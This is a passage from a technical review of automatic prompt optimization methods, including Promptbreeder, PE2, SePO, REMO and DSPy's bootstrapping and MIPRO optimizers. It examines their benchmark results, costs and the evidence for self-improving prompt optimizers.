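Identical prompts score 1, and the program leaves out any prompt that scores above 0.95 against another on the list.

Promptbreeder has three more measures for a search that gets stuck. The first puts about 50 random characters before the model's input to push the model towards unusual output. The second, called fitness sharing, lowers the scores of prompts that have many close relatives in the population. The third lets the temperature evolve, starting between 1.0 and 2.0 for each unit and shifting by up to 0.2 with each copy. OPRO did badly at temperatures of 1.5 and above, but Promptbreeder can probably tolerate more bad proposals because the winner of each tournament always stays in the population.

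In the run that Fernando and colleagues present as typical, the task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and scores rose throughout about 1,000 evaluations. That is better than APE's three rounds, but Promptbreeder reaches a plateau too, as the researchers generally ended their runs when training scores seemed to level off. The researchers tested versions of Promptbreeder with parts removed, but never removed these diversity measures, so it is hard to tell how much they helped.

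### Results

Fernando and colleagues tested Promptbreeder on eight sets of maths and commonsense questions. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy of PaLM 2-L on six of them. SVAMP and AddSub contain simple maths word problems, AQuA-RAT has multiple-choice algebra problems, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

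| Prompt (accuracy in %) | GSM8K | SVAMP | AddSub | AQuA-RAT | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 66.5 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.9 | 37.3 |
| Plan-and-Solve+ | 60.5 | 86.3 | 74.4 | 39.4 | 73.3 | 50.1 |
| APE's longer sentence | 77.9 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 45.7 | 67.3 | 38.4 |
| OPRO's "Take a deep breath" | 80.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Problem description alone | 60.1 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 59.4 | 85.3 | 15.9 |
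| 2,000 initial prompts, no evolution | 65.5 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 81.9 | 70.1 |
| Promptbreeder | 83.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 62.2 | 85.4 | 71.8 |

The original table also has rows in brackets for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Those figures come from the Plan-and-Solve paper and can't be compared with the PaLM results. With text-davinci-003, for example, Plan-and-Solve+ scored 92.2% on AddSub, higher than any prompt scored with PaLM 2-L.

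Promptbreeder has the highest score on GSM8K, but the comparison with the rows above it is uneven. Plan-and-Solve+ is a fixed, hand-written prompt that asks the model to extract the relevant numbers, make a plan and carry it out. APE found its sentence by searching with a different model. Neither prompt was tuned for PaLM 2-L, whereas Promptbreeder searched separately on each set of questions.

OPRO is the more interesting rival because it did tune its instruction for PaLM 2-L, and Promptbreeder beats it by 3.7 points. But OPRO's 80.2% comes from its own paper, and the two groups tested prompts differently. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues measured 58.8% for APE's sentence, while Fernando and colleagues measured 77.9%. For "Let's think step by step.", Yang and colleagues got the higher score, 71.8% against 66.5%. If the set-up alone can change a prompt's score by 19 points, a lead of 3.7 points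 doesn't show which method searches better.

The two rows above Promptbreeder in the table are more informative. Fernando and colleagues added them in the 2024 version of their paper, using their own set-up. With the problem description as both task prompts, PaLM 2-L scored 60.1% on GSM8K. A batch of 2,000 initial prompts, with no evolution, reached 65.5%. Evolution added another 18.4 points, far too much to be luck on that test set.

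On the seven question sets other than GSM8K, evolution gained only 0.3 to 4.3 points over the batch of 2,000. Several of these gains could be chance, because some of the sets are small (the smallest had 198 training questions). Promptbreeder only equalled the problem description on AddSub and beat it by 0.1 points on CommonsenseQA. The description's 15.9% on StrategyQA is also misleading. Guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so most of those answers were probably in a form the grading program didn't accept.

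Adding worked answers helped on most datasets but not on GSM8K, where the few-shot score was 83.5%. On CommonsenseQA, hand-written demonstrations beat the evolved ones, 87.4% to 85.9%. Few-shot Promptbreeder also matched or beat APE on 21 of the 24 simple language tasks from APE's paper, though APE's results came from an OpenAI model. Promptbreeder lost on the other three, including a task of rewriting sentences more formally, where it scored 7% against APE's 70%.

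Promptbreeder also worked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In two runs on GSM8K with different versions of that model, the evolved prompts scored 65.5% and 63.9%, compared with 52.5% and 53% for "Let's think step by step."

The hate-speech test, on a collection of online comments called ETHOS, needed a different kind of prompt. The model classified 80% of the comments correctly with the starting description, "Determine whether a text contains hate speech", and 89% with the evolved pair of prompts. Together, the pair runs to several paragraphs and includes a definition of hate speech, a list of signs to look for, and a reminder to consider the context, since satire may not count. A person asked to write careful guidelines might have written something similar. Fernando and colleagues compared the evolved prompts only with the one-line description, so the 9-point gain may come from having any detailed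 guidelines at all.

Promptbreeder's performance also depends on that first human sentence. When Fernando and colleagues replaced the GSM8K description with "Write some text", the best unit improved from 57.5% to 66.6% over 2,500 evaluations. With "Write a poem", it improved from 33.8% to 57.7%. Despite these gains, both runs ended well below the 83.9% that Promptbreeder reached from an accurate description.

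### Cost

A typical run on maths questions took 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations. Each covered 100 questions, with two calls per question:

$$(1{,}000\text{ to }2{,}000)\times 100\times 2=200{,}000\text{ to }400{,}000\ \text{calls}$$

Writing the new prompts adds only one or two calls per tournament. In total, a Promptbreeder run makes ten to twenty times as many calls as a standard EvoPrompt run and at most about as many as a full OPRO run.

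Fernando and colleagues report that 20 generations used about 301 million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 6 million output tokens, and took an estimated 12 hours. They usually ran 8 to 16 copies of the model at once. Over 200,000 calls, this averages about 1,500 input tokens and 30 output tokens per call. That is a lot of input for a short question and a one-line prompt, so the estimate probably describes a few-shot run. The GPT-3.5 experiments had a budget of $300, and one of them ran for 8,000 evaluations. Fernando and colleagues consider such costs moderate because people can reuse a good prompt many times.

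### The prompts that won

The winning GSM8K prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and the second task prompt was empty. The paper's introduction includes a more conventional GSM8K prompt that didn't win, with numbered advice on notation, full sentences and neat working.

The prompt "SOLUTION" is easier to understand given its position. In the worked answers that Fernando and colleagues print, the first task prompt comes just after the question, where the answer begins. Textbooks often put the heading "Solution" there, followed by full working, so a model trained only to continue text would probably write out the working too. The fixed phrase then gets it to state a number. The results include no test with an empty first prompt, so it isn't clear how much the word itself contributes.

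Other winning prompts contain recognizable pieces of the hand-written lists. For MultiArith, another set of maths problems, the second task prompt includes "Explain the problem to someone else as a way to simplify it." This closely follows one of the 56 mutation prompts, and the next sentence is a thinking style copied word for word. One of the GPT-3.5 prompts asks for the answer "while considering diversity and taking breaks as needed", and one of the mutation prompts recommends taking a break. In these cases, the search combined existing advice more than it invented new advice.

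Some of the best-performing prompts had nothing to do with the task. The second prompt for AddSub was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." In few-shot runs, many task prompts became nonsensical, and the worked answers accounted for most of the performance.

The CommonsenseQA prompt wrongly describes the questions as maths problems. A typical question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the answer is a bank. The description that Fernando and colleagues supplied began "Solve the multiple choice math word problem", exactly as for AQuA-RAT, so they had probably copied it by accident. The winning unit kept this sentence unchanged as its first task prompt, and its second prompt also called the questions maths problems. It still scored 85.4%, presumably because the useful part of the sentence was the instruction to choose a letter from A to E. The search selected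 prompts only by accuracy, so it did not favor correcting a false statement that did no harm.

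## Does improving the instructions that change prompts help?

Fernando and colleagues claim that Promptbreeder improves prompts and also "improves the way it is improving prompts". Supporting the second claim requires evidence that later mutation prompts produce better edits than earlier ones. High scores from the final task prompts aren't enough, because a search may do well by trying many different mutation prompts, even if those at the end are no better than those at the start.

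### Success rates of the operators

For GSM8K, Fernando and colleagues report how often each operator produced a copy that scored higher than its parent:

| Operator | Copies that beat their parent | Role of the unit's mutation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hyper-mutation | 42% | Discarded for a new one |
| Lineage | 26% | None |
| First-order hyper-mutation | 23% | Revised, then applied |
| Rank and index | 12.7% | Applied unchanged |
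| Direct mutation (two operators) | 12% | Applied unchanged by one of the two |
| Plain list | 10.7% | None |
| Lamarckian | 6.3% | None |

Promptbreeder concludes that every operator matters, including hyper-mutation. Zero-order hyper-mutation has by far the highest rate, but it discards the old mutation prompt, so it works the same way late in a run as early on. Only first-order hyper-mutation, with a rate of 23%, revises a mutation prompt that has already survived selection.

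That 23% is still almost twice the 12% for direct mutation, but the comparison may overstate how much revising a mutation prompt helps, because the 12% combines two operators. One applies the unit's mutation prompt, while the other ignores it and asks for a list of 100 hints. When Fernando and colleagues counted successes by mutation prompt, the requests for 100 hints succeeded only about 4% of the time. If the program used both operators equally often, the one that applies the mutation prompt must have succeeded about 20% of the time, which would leave very little advantage for revising.

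Chance also inflates these rates, because the program scores each unit on a random batch of 100 questions. Suppose an operator changed nothing, and parent and copy would both get 80% of all the questions right. On fresh batches, the copy would score higher than the parent about 46% of the time. The parent's score is probably a little lucky, because it has just won a tournament, but the copy would still score higher about 30% of the time if the parent had beaten an equally good rival. An operator that did nothing could therefore have ranked first or second in the table. A rate of 12% probably means that most of the edits did harm, but a rate of 42% could mean that the edits were good or only that they had little effect.

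### The evolved mutation prompts

Fernando and colleagues list the six most successful mutation prompts that evolved during a GSM8K run, with the share of applications that produced a better task prompt. Most of them closely resemble text that the researchers had written themselves:

| Evolved mutation prompt | Success rate | Closest hand-written text |
|---|---|---|
| "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" | 24.13% | The hyper-mutation prompt, with "summarize" |
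| "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences", plus a request for simple wording | 17.8% | None |
| "As a really good teacher, explain the instruction", as if to a child | 16.2% | One of the 56 starting mutation prompts, almost word for word |
| "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child" | 10.0% | Partly the same starting prompt |
| "100 hints" | 4.3% | The zero-order operator's request for hints |
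| "A list of 100 hints" | 3.4% | The same request |

The most successful mutation prompt is the hyper-mutation prompt with British spelling, so a person had written its wording before the run began. Perhaps the model repeated the request when asked to improve a mutation prompt, and the program stored the result. The best mutation prompt with new wording did worse, at 17.8%.

Promptbreeder reports another experiment that fits this, in which every unit started with the mutation prompt "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" instead of one chosen at random from the 56. On GSM8K, this worked better than the random choice. It was the only case in which the paper found that removing one of the self-referential parts helped.

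The search may still have been useful for picking out good mutation prompts from a mixed list. But only the two "Simplify" prompts look like improvements it may have invented, rather than instructions it selected from those people wrote.

### Removing the self-referential parts

Fernando and colleagues also removed parts of Promptbreeder one at a time on the maths datasets and on ETHOS, the hate-speech dataset. These runs were small, with 10 units and 200 evaluations. For each generation, they calculated how often the reduced version scored higher than the full one, then added up the results over the run. Removing a part usually lowered the scores. On every dataset, the most useful part was the step before evolution starts, which rewords the problem description into varied initial task prompts.

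This is weak evidence about hyper-mutation. A run of 200 evaluations has 100 tournaments, each producing one changed copy. If the program chose evenly among nine operators, as Fernando and colleagues describe, only about 22 of those copies came from hyper-mutation, and about 11 from the first-order version that builds on earlier mutation prompts. When they removed hyper-mutation, they replaced it with direct mutation, which half the time meant using the weak request for hints, so the full version could have won simply because the replacement was poor.

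A further series of experiments on ETHOS shows the size of the effects more clearly. Fernando and colleagues replaced the usual problem description with "Solve the Problem", which gave the model no information about hate speech.

| Version of Promptbreeder | Accuracy on ETHOS (%) |
|---|---|
| Full | 81.6 |
| Without the Lamarckian operator | 64.6 |
| Without hyper-mutation, varied initial mutation prompts or reworded initial task prompts | 68.7 |
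| The 68.7% version with hyper-mutation restored | 70.4 |
| The 70.4% version with varied initial mutation prompts restored | 73.7 |

The Lamarckian operator mattered most here, although it had the lowest success rate on GSM8K. It works from answered examples, so it could add information about the task that the description lacked. Restoring hyper-mutation added 1.7 points, and restoring the varied initial mutation prompts added 3.3. The remaining 7.9 points must come from the reworded task prompts, the only part still missing. Restoring the parts in a different order might have changed how much each one added, and a gain of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance if each version ran only once. The full version scored 1.6 points higher than the usual one-line description, which scored 80% without any evolution.

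Another comparison looks much more favorable to Promptbreeder. On the 24 simple language tasks from APE's paper, Fernando and colleagues tested a restricted version that used APE's method for writing initial prompts and its fixed mutation prompt, which asks for a variation with the same meaning. Full few-shot Promptbreeder did better on 21 tasks, often by a huge margin. In naming a word's first letter, for example, it scored 100% against 1%. But the restricted version changed both the initial prompts and the mutation prompt, and it may also have lacked worked answers. The comparison shows that asking for paraphrases is a poor way to run this search with PaLM 2-L. A good fixed mutation prompt, such as the one with the 24.13% success rate, would have been a stronger baseline.

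### A test for a better improver

A direct test would compare early and late mutation prompts on the same starting material. Let $q(P)$ be the accuracy of a task prompt $P$ over all questions of its kind. The success rate of a mutation prompt $M$ is then

$$s(M)=\Pr\big[\,q(\mathrm{LLM}(M+P))>q(P)\,\big]$$

where $P$ comes from a fixed set of starting prompts. If $M_0$ is a mutation prompt from the start of a run and $M_{20}$ one from the twentieth generation, the process has produced a better improver if $s(M_{20})$ is reliably higher than $s(M_0)$. The average size of the gains matters too, since many tiny improvements can be worth less than one large one.

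Mutation prompts have to be compared on the same starting prompts because weak prompts are easier to improve. A mutation prompt that often raises a task prompt's score from 40% to 60% may do nothing for one that already scores 84%. As task prompts improve during a run, success rates would tend to fall even if the mutation prompts were getting better. A mutation prompt that happened to be paired with weak task prompts would also look better than it was.

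A stronger version of the test takes its starting prompts from tasks that the search did not use. If $M_{20}$ contains advice that helps only with maths questions, it may do well on GSM8K without being better at improving prompts in general.

Fernando and colleagues did not run this test. They reported success rates for a whole run, so we can't tell whether the rates rose from one generation to the next. Testing 200 edits from each of two generations on 500 questions per edit, at two calls per question, would take 400,000 calls, as many as a long Promptbreeder run.

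### Better instructions written by hand

Evolving mutation prompts can only help if their wording matters. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), Ye, Axmed and colleagues tested this by rewriting the meta-prompt themselves. Their method, PE2, opens the meta-prompt with a detailed explanation of prompt engineering and specifies where the new prompt will go relative to the question. It also gives the optimizer model a list of questions to work through for each example, such as whether the current prompt describes the task correctly.

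Ye and colleagues compared PE2 with a repeated version of APE, which only paraphrases, and with APO, a method by Pryzant and colleagues that briefly asks the model to examine errors before rewriting. All three methods had the same budget and ran for three rounds, with four new versions of the four best prompts in each round. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered the questions.

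| Method | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 86.0 | 60.9 |
| Repeated APE | 88.5 | 62.7 |
| APO | 88.5 | 63.1 |
| PE2 | 92.3 | 64.0 |

PE2's lead of 0.9 points over APO on GSM8K is small enough to be due to chance. PE2 had a clearer advantage on tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 8, where the optimizer model had to infer the rules from examples. It beat APO on 11 of these 12 tasks, by an average of 6.9 points. It also improved a 5,000-token prompt used in a real product, raising its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by 8.0%.

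Ye and colleagues got mixed results when they removed parts of the meta-prompt. Removing the list of questions lowered the validation score on GSM8K from 68% to 61% and on MultiArith from 92% to 87%. Removing the information about the prompt's position lowered the GSM8K score to 63% but raised the MultiArith score to 93%. They also found that removing any of the three parts made new prompts vary more in quality and produced more poor ones. These experiments measure nearly the same thing as the test for a better improver would, except that people wrote all the versions of the meta-prompt.

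More detailed instructions helped only to the extent that the model followed them. Ye and colleagues wrote in the meta-prompt that the reference answers were "absolutely correct", but GPT-4 sometimes refused to edit a prompt and replied that "the prompt is correct, but the label is incorrect". When they hinted that a task might use another number base, GPT-4 once chose base 80.

In another run on base-8 addition, PE2 produced the false rule of adding the numbers normally, then adding 2 if both are below 50 and 22 otherwise. This rule got 37% of the test questions right, while a prompt that correctly asked for base-8 addition got 17% before optimization and 28% after. Judging improvers only by scores can therefore favor one that finds better shortcuts.

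Ye and colleagues left the obvious next step, having PE2 improve its own meta-prompt, for future work.

### MetaSPO and REMO

MetaSPO, which Choi, Baek and Hwang published in 2025, looks for a single system prompt that works across many tasks. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before any question. An outer loop revises this prompt while an inner loop revises the prompts for individual tasks. As Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) point out in *SePO*, people wrote the instructions for making these revisions, and MetaSPO does not change them.

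Tao and colleagues also tested MetaSPO's published system prompt on five benchmarks. It averaged 71.3%, slightly below the 71.9% from simple hand-written prompts. But they did not rerun MetaSPO for their own models or tasks, so the result is weak evidence about how well it searches for prompts.

*Reflection-Enhanced Meta-Optimization* (Wu and Qu, 2025) describes REMO, which builds on TextGrad, a method in which a model criticizes a prompt's failures and then rewrites the prompt. In REMO, the model that rewrites the prompt, called the optimizer, has its own prompt, and a model revises that prompt based on whether recent changes raised the validation score. REMO can also keep a "mistake notebook" of questions answered wrongly and show similar ones to the model that answers new questions.

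With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the version that revised only the optimizer's prompt scored 93.2% on the GSM8K test set after five passes through the training data, while ordinary TextGrad scored 63.0%. The 30-point gap is suspect because TextGrad had scored 90.0% on the validation questions. Wu and Qu attribute the drop to overfitting, which is hard to believe. They trained on 6,973 of the 7,473 training questions, presumably leaving 500 for validation, and luck would not inflate a score on 500 questions by 27 points. A fault in the test set-up, such as answers in a format the grading program rejected, seems more likely.

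The comparison within REMO is more useful. REMO scored 89.8% with the mistake notebook and a fixed optimizer prompt, and 90.5% when it also revised that prompt. Revision therefore added 0.7 points to the notebook's score, but the combination did worse than revision alone. The full system took three to five times as long to train as TextGrad. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) notes that researchers typically report methods that evolve prompts as wins on a single benchmark, and REMO is an example.

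### SePO: a prompt that revises itself

Promptbreeder always has a fixed instruction at the top, the hyper-mutation prompt. Tao and colleagues remove it by giving one prompt both jobs. Their "prompt agent" is a language model with a system prompt that tells it how to improve other prompts. During what they call pre-training, the model follows that system prompt in order to rewrite the system prompt itself. In the notation used for Promptbreeder, with $E$ for a batch of graded answers,

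$$M'=\mathrm{LLM}(M+M+E)$$

The first $M$ is the instruction the model follows and the second is the text it revises. The program scores $M'$ by how much it helps the prompt agent raise accuracy on a set of training tasks. It keeps $M'$ in an archive if $M'$ scores at least as well as its parent, and any prompt in the archive can become a parent later. People still supply the scoring rule, the search program and the template that presents the results to the model. Escher-Loop, from April 2026, tries something similar with code.

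Pre-training lasts only five generations, with two new prompts in each. The program then freezes the best prompt and uses it to write task prompts for a particular benchmark, again over five generations of two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the questions.

The original system prompt told the model to study the successes and failures, propose edits and pick the best ones. The evolved one added five principles, including never to discourage step-by-step reasoning and to preserve whatever already works. Some of the advice is very specific, such as a warning against confusing a circle's diameter with its radius, which probably reflects the training tasks.

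Tao and colleagues also ran the second stage with the original, hand-written prompt agent. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to the test for a better improver, because both versions start from the same task prompts and get the same number of attempts, and only the instructions for improving prompts differ. However, it measures final accuracy, not how often single edits succeed.

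The benchmarks were AIME'25 (competition maths), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles on grids), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP (short Python programs) and Sudoku on a 4×4 grid. Pre-training included material related to most of these tasks. Tao and colleagues repeated the pre-training without that material and reported how much accuracy fell. The last column of the table shows the main results minus those falls.

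| Accuracy (%) | No optimization | Hand-written prompt agent | Evolved on the target task alone | Evolved on several tasks | Evolved without related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | 57.55 | 62.81 | 60.94 | 64.22 | 62.9 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 37.30 | 39.76 | 37.46 | 43.39 | 38.4 |
| GPQA | 76.46 | 76.21 | 76.72 | 78.18 | 76.5 |
| MBPP | 91.20 | 95.95 | 95.55 | 96.20 | about 96 |
| Sudoku | 96.95 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.90 | 99.90 |
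| Average | 71.89 | 74.94 | 74.09 | 76.38 | – |

SePO's main result is a gain of 4.49 points over the unoptimized prompts. The hand-written prompt agent alone gained 3.05 points, so self-improvement accounts for the other 1.44. Half of those 1.44 points come from ARC-AGI-1, whose training puzzles were part of the pre-training. The figures are averages over five runs, but Tao and colleagues don't report the spread between runs in their main results, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

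The evolved prompt agent also used extra computation. Pre-training cost $37.14, and the second stage cost $2.41 to $15.51 per task. A fairer comparison would let the hand-written agent spend the same total on testing more task prompts.

On new tasks, the evolved agent's advantage seems to vanish. Sudoku was too easy to separate it from the hand-written prompt agent. Tao and colleagues cite Sudoku as evidence of a general skill, because it was never part of the pre-training and accuracy still rose from 96.95% to 99.90%, but the hand-written agent reached 99.95%. The other four tasks are more informative. Without related pre-training, the evolved agent was roughly level with the hand-written one on three of them and about 1.3 points behind on ARC-AGI-1. Pre-training seems to have taught it something about particular kinds of task, but there is little sign that it got better at improving prompts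 in general.

Evolving the prompt agent on only the target task, as Promptbreeder does, did even worse. The resulting agent trailed the hand-written one on four of the five benchmarks and by 0.85 points on average. Any benefit from self-improvement in SePO therefore depends on training across several tasks.

The search program mattered more than the evolved instructions. When Tao and colleagues dropped the archive and always built on the latest prompt, the average score fell by 3.74 points, while removing self-improvement lowered it by only 1.44. They attribute TextGrad's low average of 70.39% to its fixed, hand-written optimizer, but that can't be the main reason, because SePO's own hand-written prompt agent beat TextGrad by more than 4 points.

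SePO also beat the unoptimized prompts, by 2.13 points on average, when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview answered the questions. Tao and colleagues did not report results for the hand-written prompt agent with this pair, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from self-improvement.

### Learning from one task to the next

An optimizer could also improve by remembering what worked, without rewriting its main instruction. Hu (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. The agents attempt each task only once, as they might in real use, where mistakes can have lasting consequences and retries may be impossible.

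Hu started from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which an agent builds a playbook of lessons from earlier tasks. In ordinary ACE, the agent has a memory but the optimizer that writes the playbook does not. Hu tested two versions in which the optimizer also had a memory. In one of them, it prepared by retrying tasks offline. On AppWorld, a benchmark of related tasks that reuse the same interfaces, neither version reliably beat its ACE-style baseline. With a smaller model, the optimizer with a memory produced a much longer playbook and did worse.

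AppWorld may be a poor test of this benefit, because the agent can already reuse so much from its own playbook. Hu then tested whether ordinary ACE still helped on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark of tool use. ACE brought no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt.

To investigate why, Hu built an automated process to examine 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74, and evidence of mistakes by the agent in only 35. The sample included only tasks that agents often failed, so it doesn't show how common such problems are in Toolathlon as a whole. But it does show that a low score can be a poor guide to what an agent should learn. Learning from such scores is even harder for an optimizer, which must work out whether the benchmark, the agent or its own last revision caused the failure.

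## How does DSPy compile prompts for a whole program?

Many systems call a language model more than once per question, for instance to write a search query and then to answer from the results, and each call has its own prompt. Usually only the final answer has a reference to check it against, so when it is wrong, it is hard to tell which prompt to change. If an optimizer changes two prompts and accuracy rises from 40% to 44%, both changes may have helped, or one may have raised accuracy by 7 points while the other lowered it by 3. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

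OPRO and EvoPrompt avoid the problem by optimizing a single prompt. In *DSPy* (2023), Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues presented a framework of the same name, in which people write such systems as ordinary Python programs and software tunes all the prompts together. Let $s_i$ be the instruction and demonstrations in the $i$-th prompt of a program $\Phi$ with $m$ prompts. As Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) put it in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, the aim is to find

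$$\arg\max_{s_1,\dots,s_m}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mu\big(\Phi_{s_1,\dots,s_m}(x),\,y\big)$$

where $D$ is the training set. The scoring rule $\mu$ applies only to the program's final output, so no $s_i$ has a score of its own. Changing one prompt at a time would separate their effects, but Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found this much slower and no more effective. A better search query may also bring no gain until the prompt that reads the results improves.

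### Signatures, modules and metrics

DSPy programmers normally write signatures instead of prompts. A signature is a short declaration of a model call's inputs and outputs, such as "question -> answer". DSPy expands this into a basic prompt that begins "Given the fields 'question', produce the fields 'answer'." A module applies a prompting technique to a signature. The simplest module, Predict, prompts the model for the output directly, while ChainOfThought adds a field for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Programmers link the modules together with Python code.

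The programmer also supplies some training questions and a metric, a function that scores the program's output. An optimizer then searches for instructions and demonstrations that raise the score. Khattab and colleagues called optimizers "teleprompters", because they automate prompting from a distance, but DSPy's documentation no longer uses that name.

In DSPy, compiling a program means running an optimizer on it. The optimizer returns a copy of the program with new prompts and leaves the original unchanged. The language model's weights stay frozen unless the programmer chooses an optimizer that fine-tunes the model.

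### Bootstrapping a two-step program

One DSPy program from Khattab and colleagues answers questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One module writes search queries and another writes the answer. For each question, the program writes a query and retrieves three passages, then uses them to write a second query and retrieves three more. It then answers using all six passages. This takes three model calls but only two prompts, because the same module writes both queries.

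To answer one training question, the model must find the birth year of the author of the documentary series *The Victorians*. One of the passages in its context describes the series. The model concludes that Jeremy Paxman wrote it, so its second query is "Jeremy Paxman birth year". The training data contain the question and the final answer, but no example of a good query.

Bootstrapping fills this gap with the program's own successful runs. According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a guide to the optimizers that do this, the basic version works as follows:

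1. It makes a copy of the program, called the teacher, and gives it some labelled training examples as demonstrations.
2. It runs the teacher on each training question, after removing that question from the demonstrations so that the teacher can't copy the answer.
3. It applies the metric to the final answer. If the answer passes, it keeps the trace, which is the record of every model call in that run.
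4. It turns each call in the trace into a demonstration for the module that made it. The Paxman query becomes a worked example for the query module.

By default, each module gets up to four of these demonstrations, plus enough ordinary training examples to bring the total to sixteen. Another optimizer repeats the process with the training questions in different orders, scores each resulting program on validation questions, and keeps the best.

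Bootstrapping handles credit assignment by assuming that every step was good if the final answer was right. This assumption can be wrong. The same published prompt includes a demonstration about the *Twilight* novels with a query for the release date of "the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels". The query is poor because it doesn't name *Twilight*, but the run still passed. Promptbreeder's Lamarckian operator has the same weakness. An inconsistent metric adds to the problem because it accepts whichever traces happened to pass that time.

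The teacher can use a different model from the program it teaches. A stronger model can run the program on the training questions, and its successful traces become demonstrations for a weaker one. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues did this on their two harder tasks, using traces from GPT-4o for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The weaker model's weights stay frozen, but the program no longer learns only from its own traces.

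Traces can also serve as training data. Khattab and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on traces from two compiled programs running on Llama2-13b-chat. They needed only 200 questions with answers and 800 without. T5-Large got 39.3% of the HotPotQA development questions exactly right, compared with 42.0% for the bootstrapped program on the much larger Llama model.

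### The 2023 case studies

Khattab and colleagues tested DSPy on GSM8K and HotPotQA with GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13b-chat. For GSM8K they used 200 training questions and 300 development questions, and then measured selected programs on the test set:

| Program and demonstrations (GSM8K test accuracy, %) | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no demonstrations | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| One step, bootstrapped twice | 61.7 | 36.5 |
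| Step-by-step reasoning, human-written demonstrations | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, bootstrapped | 72.9 | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning, vote among bootstrapped copies | 81.6 | – |
| Five attempts compared, bootstrapped | 76.0 | 40.2 |
| Five attempts compared, vote among bootstrapped copies | – | 46.9 |

The paper's headline result for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a rise from 33% to 82%, combines several changes. The one-step program with random demonstrations scored 33% on the development questions. Several step-by-step programs voting on each answer scored 82% on the test questions and used several times as much computation per question.

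The step-by-step program shows more clearly what bootstrapping adds. With GPT-3.5, it got 50.0% of the development questions right without demonstrations, 63.0% with random question-answer pairs, 78.6% with reasoning written by people and 80.3% with bootstrapped reasoning. On the test set, the human and bootstrapped versions were level, so bootstrapping removed the need for people to write the reasoning but didn't clearly improve on what they wrote.

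The one-step program improved because the metric checked only the last number in the output. A trace could therefore pass even if the model had written its working in the answer field. Bootstrapping used these traces as demonstrations, so the program learned to reason before answering, much as it would with step-by-step prompting.

On HotPotQA, the two-step program with GPT-3.5 got 31.2% of the test questions exactly right with random demonstrations, no better than the 31.5% GPT-3.5 scored when answering directly, without search. Bootstrapping raised the program's score to 39.6%, and a vote among several copies reached 45.6% on half of the test set. With Llama2, the three versions scored 31.3%, 36.4% and 41.0%.

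Compiling took minutes or tens of minutes, and even the more compute-intensive settings needed only a few thousand runs of the program, far fewer than a full OPRO run requires. Bootstrapping takes less compute largely because it collects demonstrations and chooses among a few sets of them instead of searching for new wording.

### MIPRO: writing instructions and searching combinations

The first DSPy optimizers couldn't improve the instructions in a program with several prompts. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed MIPRO, the Multi-prompt Instruction Proposal Optimizer, to improve these instructions while also choosing demonstrations.

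MIPRO starts by bootstrapping several sets of demonstrations for each module. A language model, the proposer, goes through the training data in batches, notes patterns and condenses them into a short summary. It also reads the program's code and summarizes what the program seems to do. The proposer then writes several candidate instructions for each module, working from a prompt that includes both summaries, some demonstrations and a tip written by the researchers, such as "Don't be afraid to be creative!" The summaries are not always reliable, and the one for a set of flower measurements ends with a question about whether it is correct.

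The last stage chooses an instruction and a set of demonstrations for every module. Two modules with 10 instructions and 10 demonstration sets each give

$$(10\times 10)^2=10{,}000\ \text{combinations}$$

Testing 10,000 combinations of instructions and example sets on 500 training questions would take 5 million runs of the program. For HotPotQA, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 30 instructions and 30 example sets for each of the program's two modules, which gives 810,000 combinations. They tested about 300, less than 0.04% of the total.

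To decide which ones to try, MIPRO uses a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts how well a combination will score from the results so far. Its surrogate is called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. This method divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, and favors choices $c$ for which this ratio is large:

$$\frac{P(c\mid \text{high-scoring trials})}{P(c\mid \text{other trials})}$$

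Suppose the search has tried 60 combinations, and 15 of them scored high. If one query instruction appears in 6 of those 15 and in 3 of the other 45, the ratio of the two frequencies is $0.40/0.067$, or about 6, so the search will use that instruction more often. MIPRO's version also considers choices jointly, so it can detect a query instruction that works well only with a particular answer instruction. MIPRO thus assigns credit by comparing many whole-program scores instead of judging each step.

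MIPRO scores each combination on a small random batch of training questions, and its surrogate model accounts for the noise in these scores. At regular intervals, it tests the combinations with the best average scores on the whole training set. It returns the one with the highest full score. The budget for HotPotQA equaled 50 full evaluations, or 25,000 runs of a program that makes three model calls per run.

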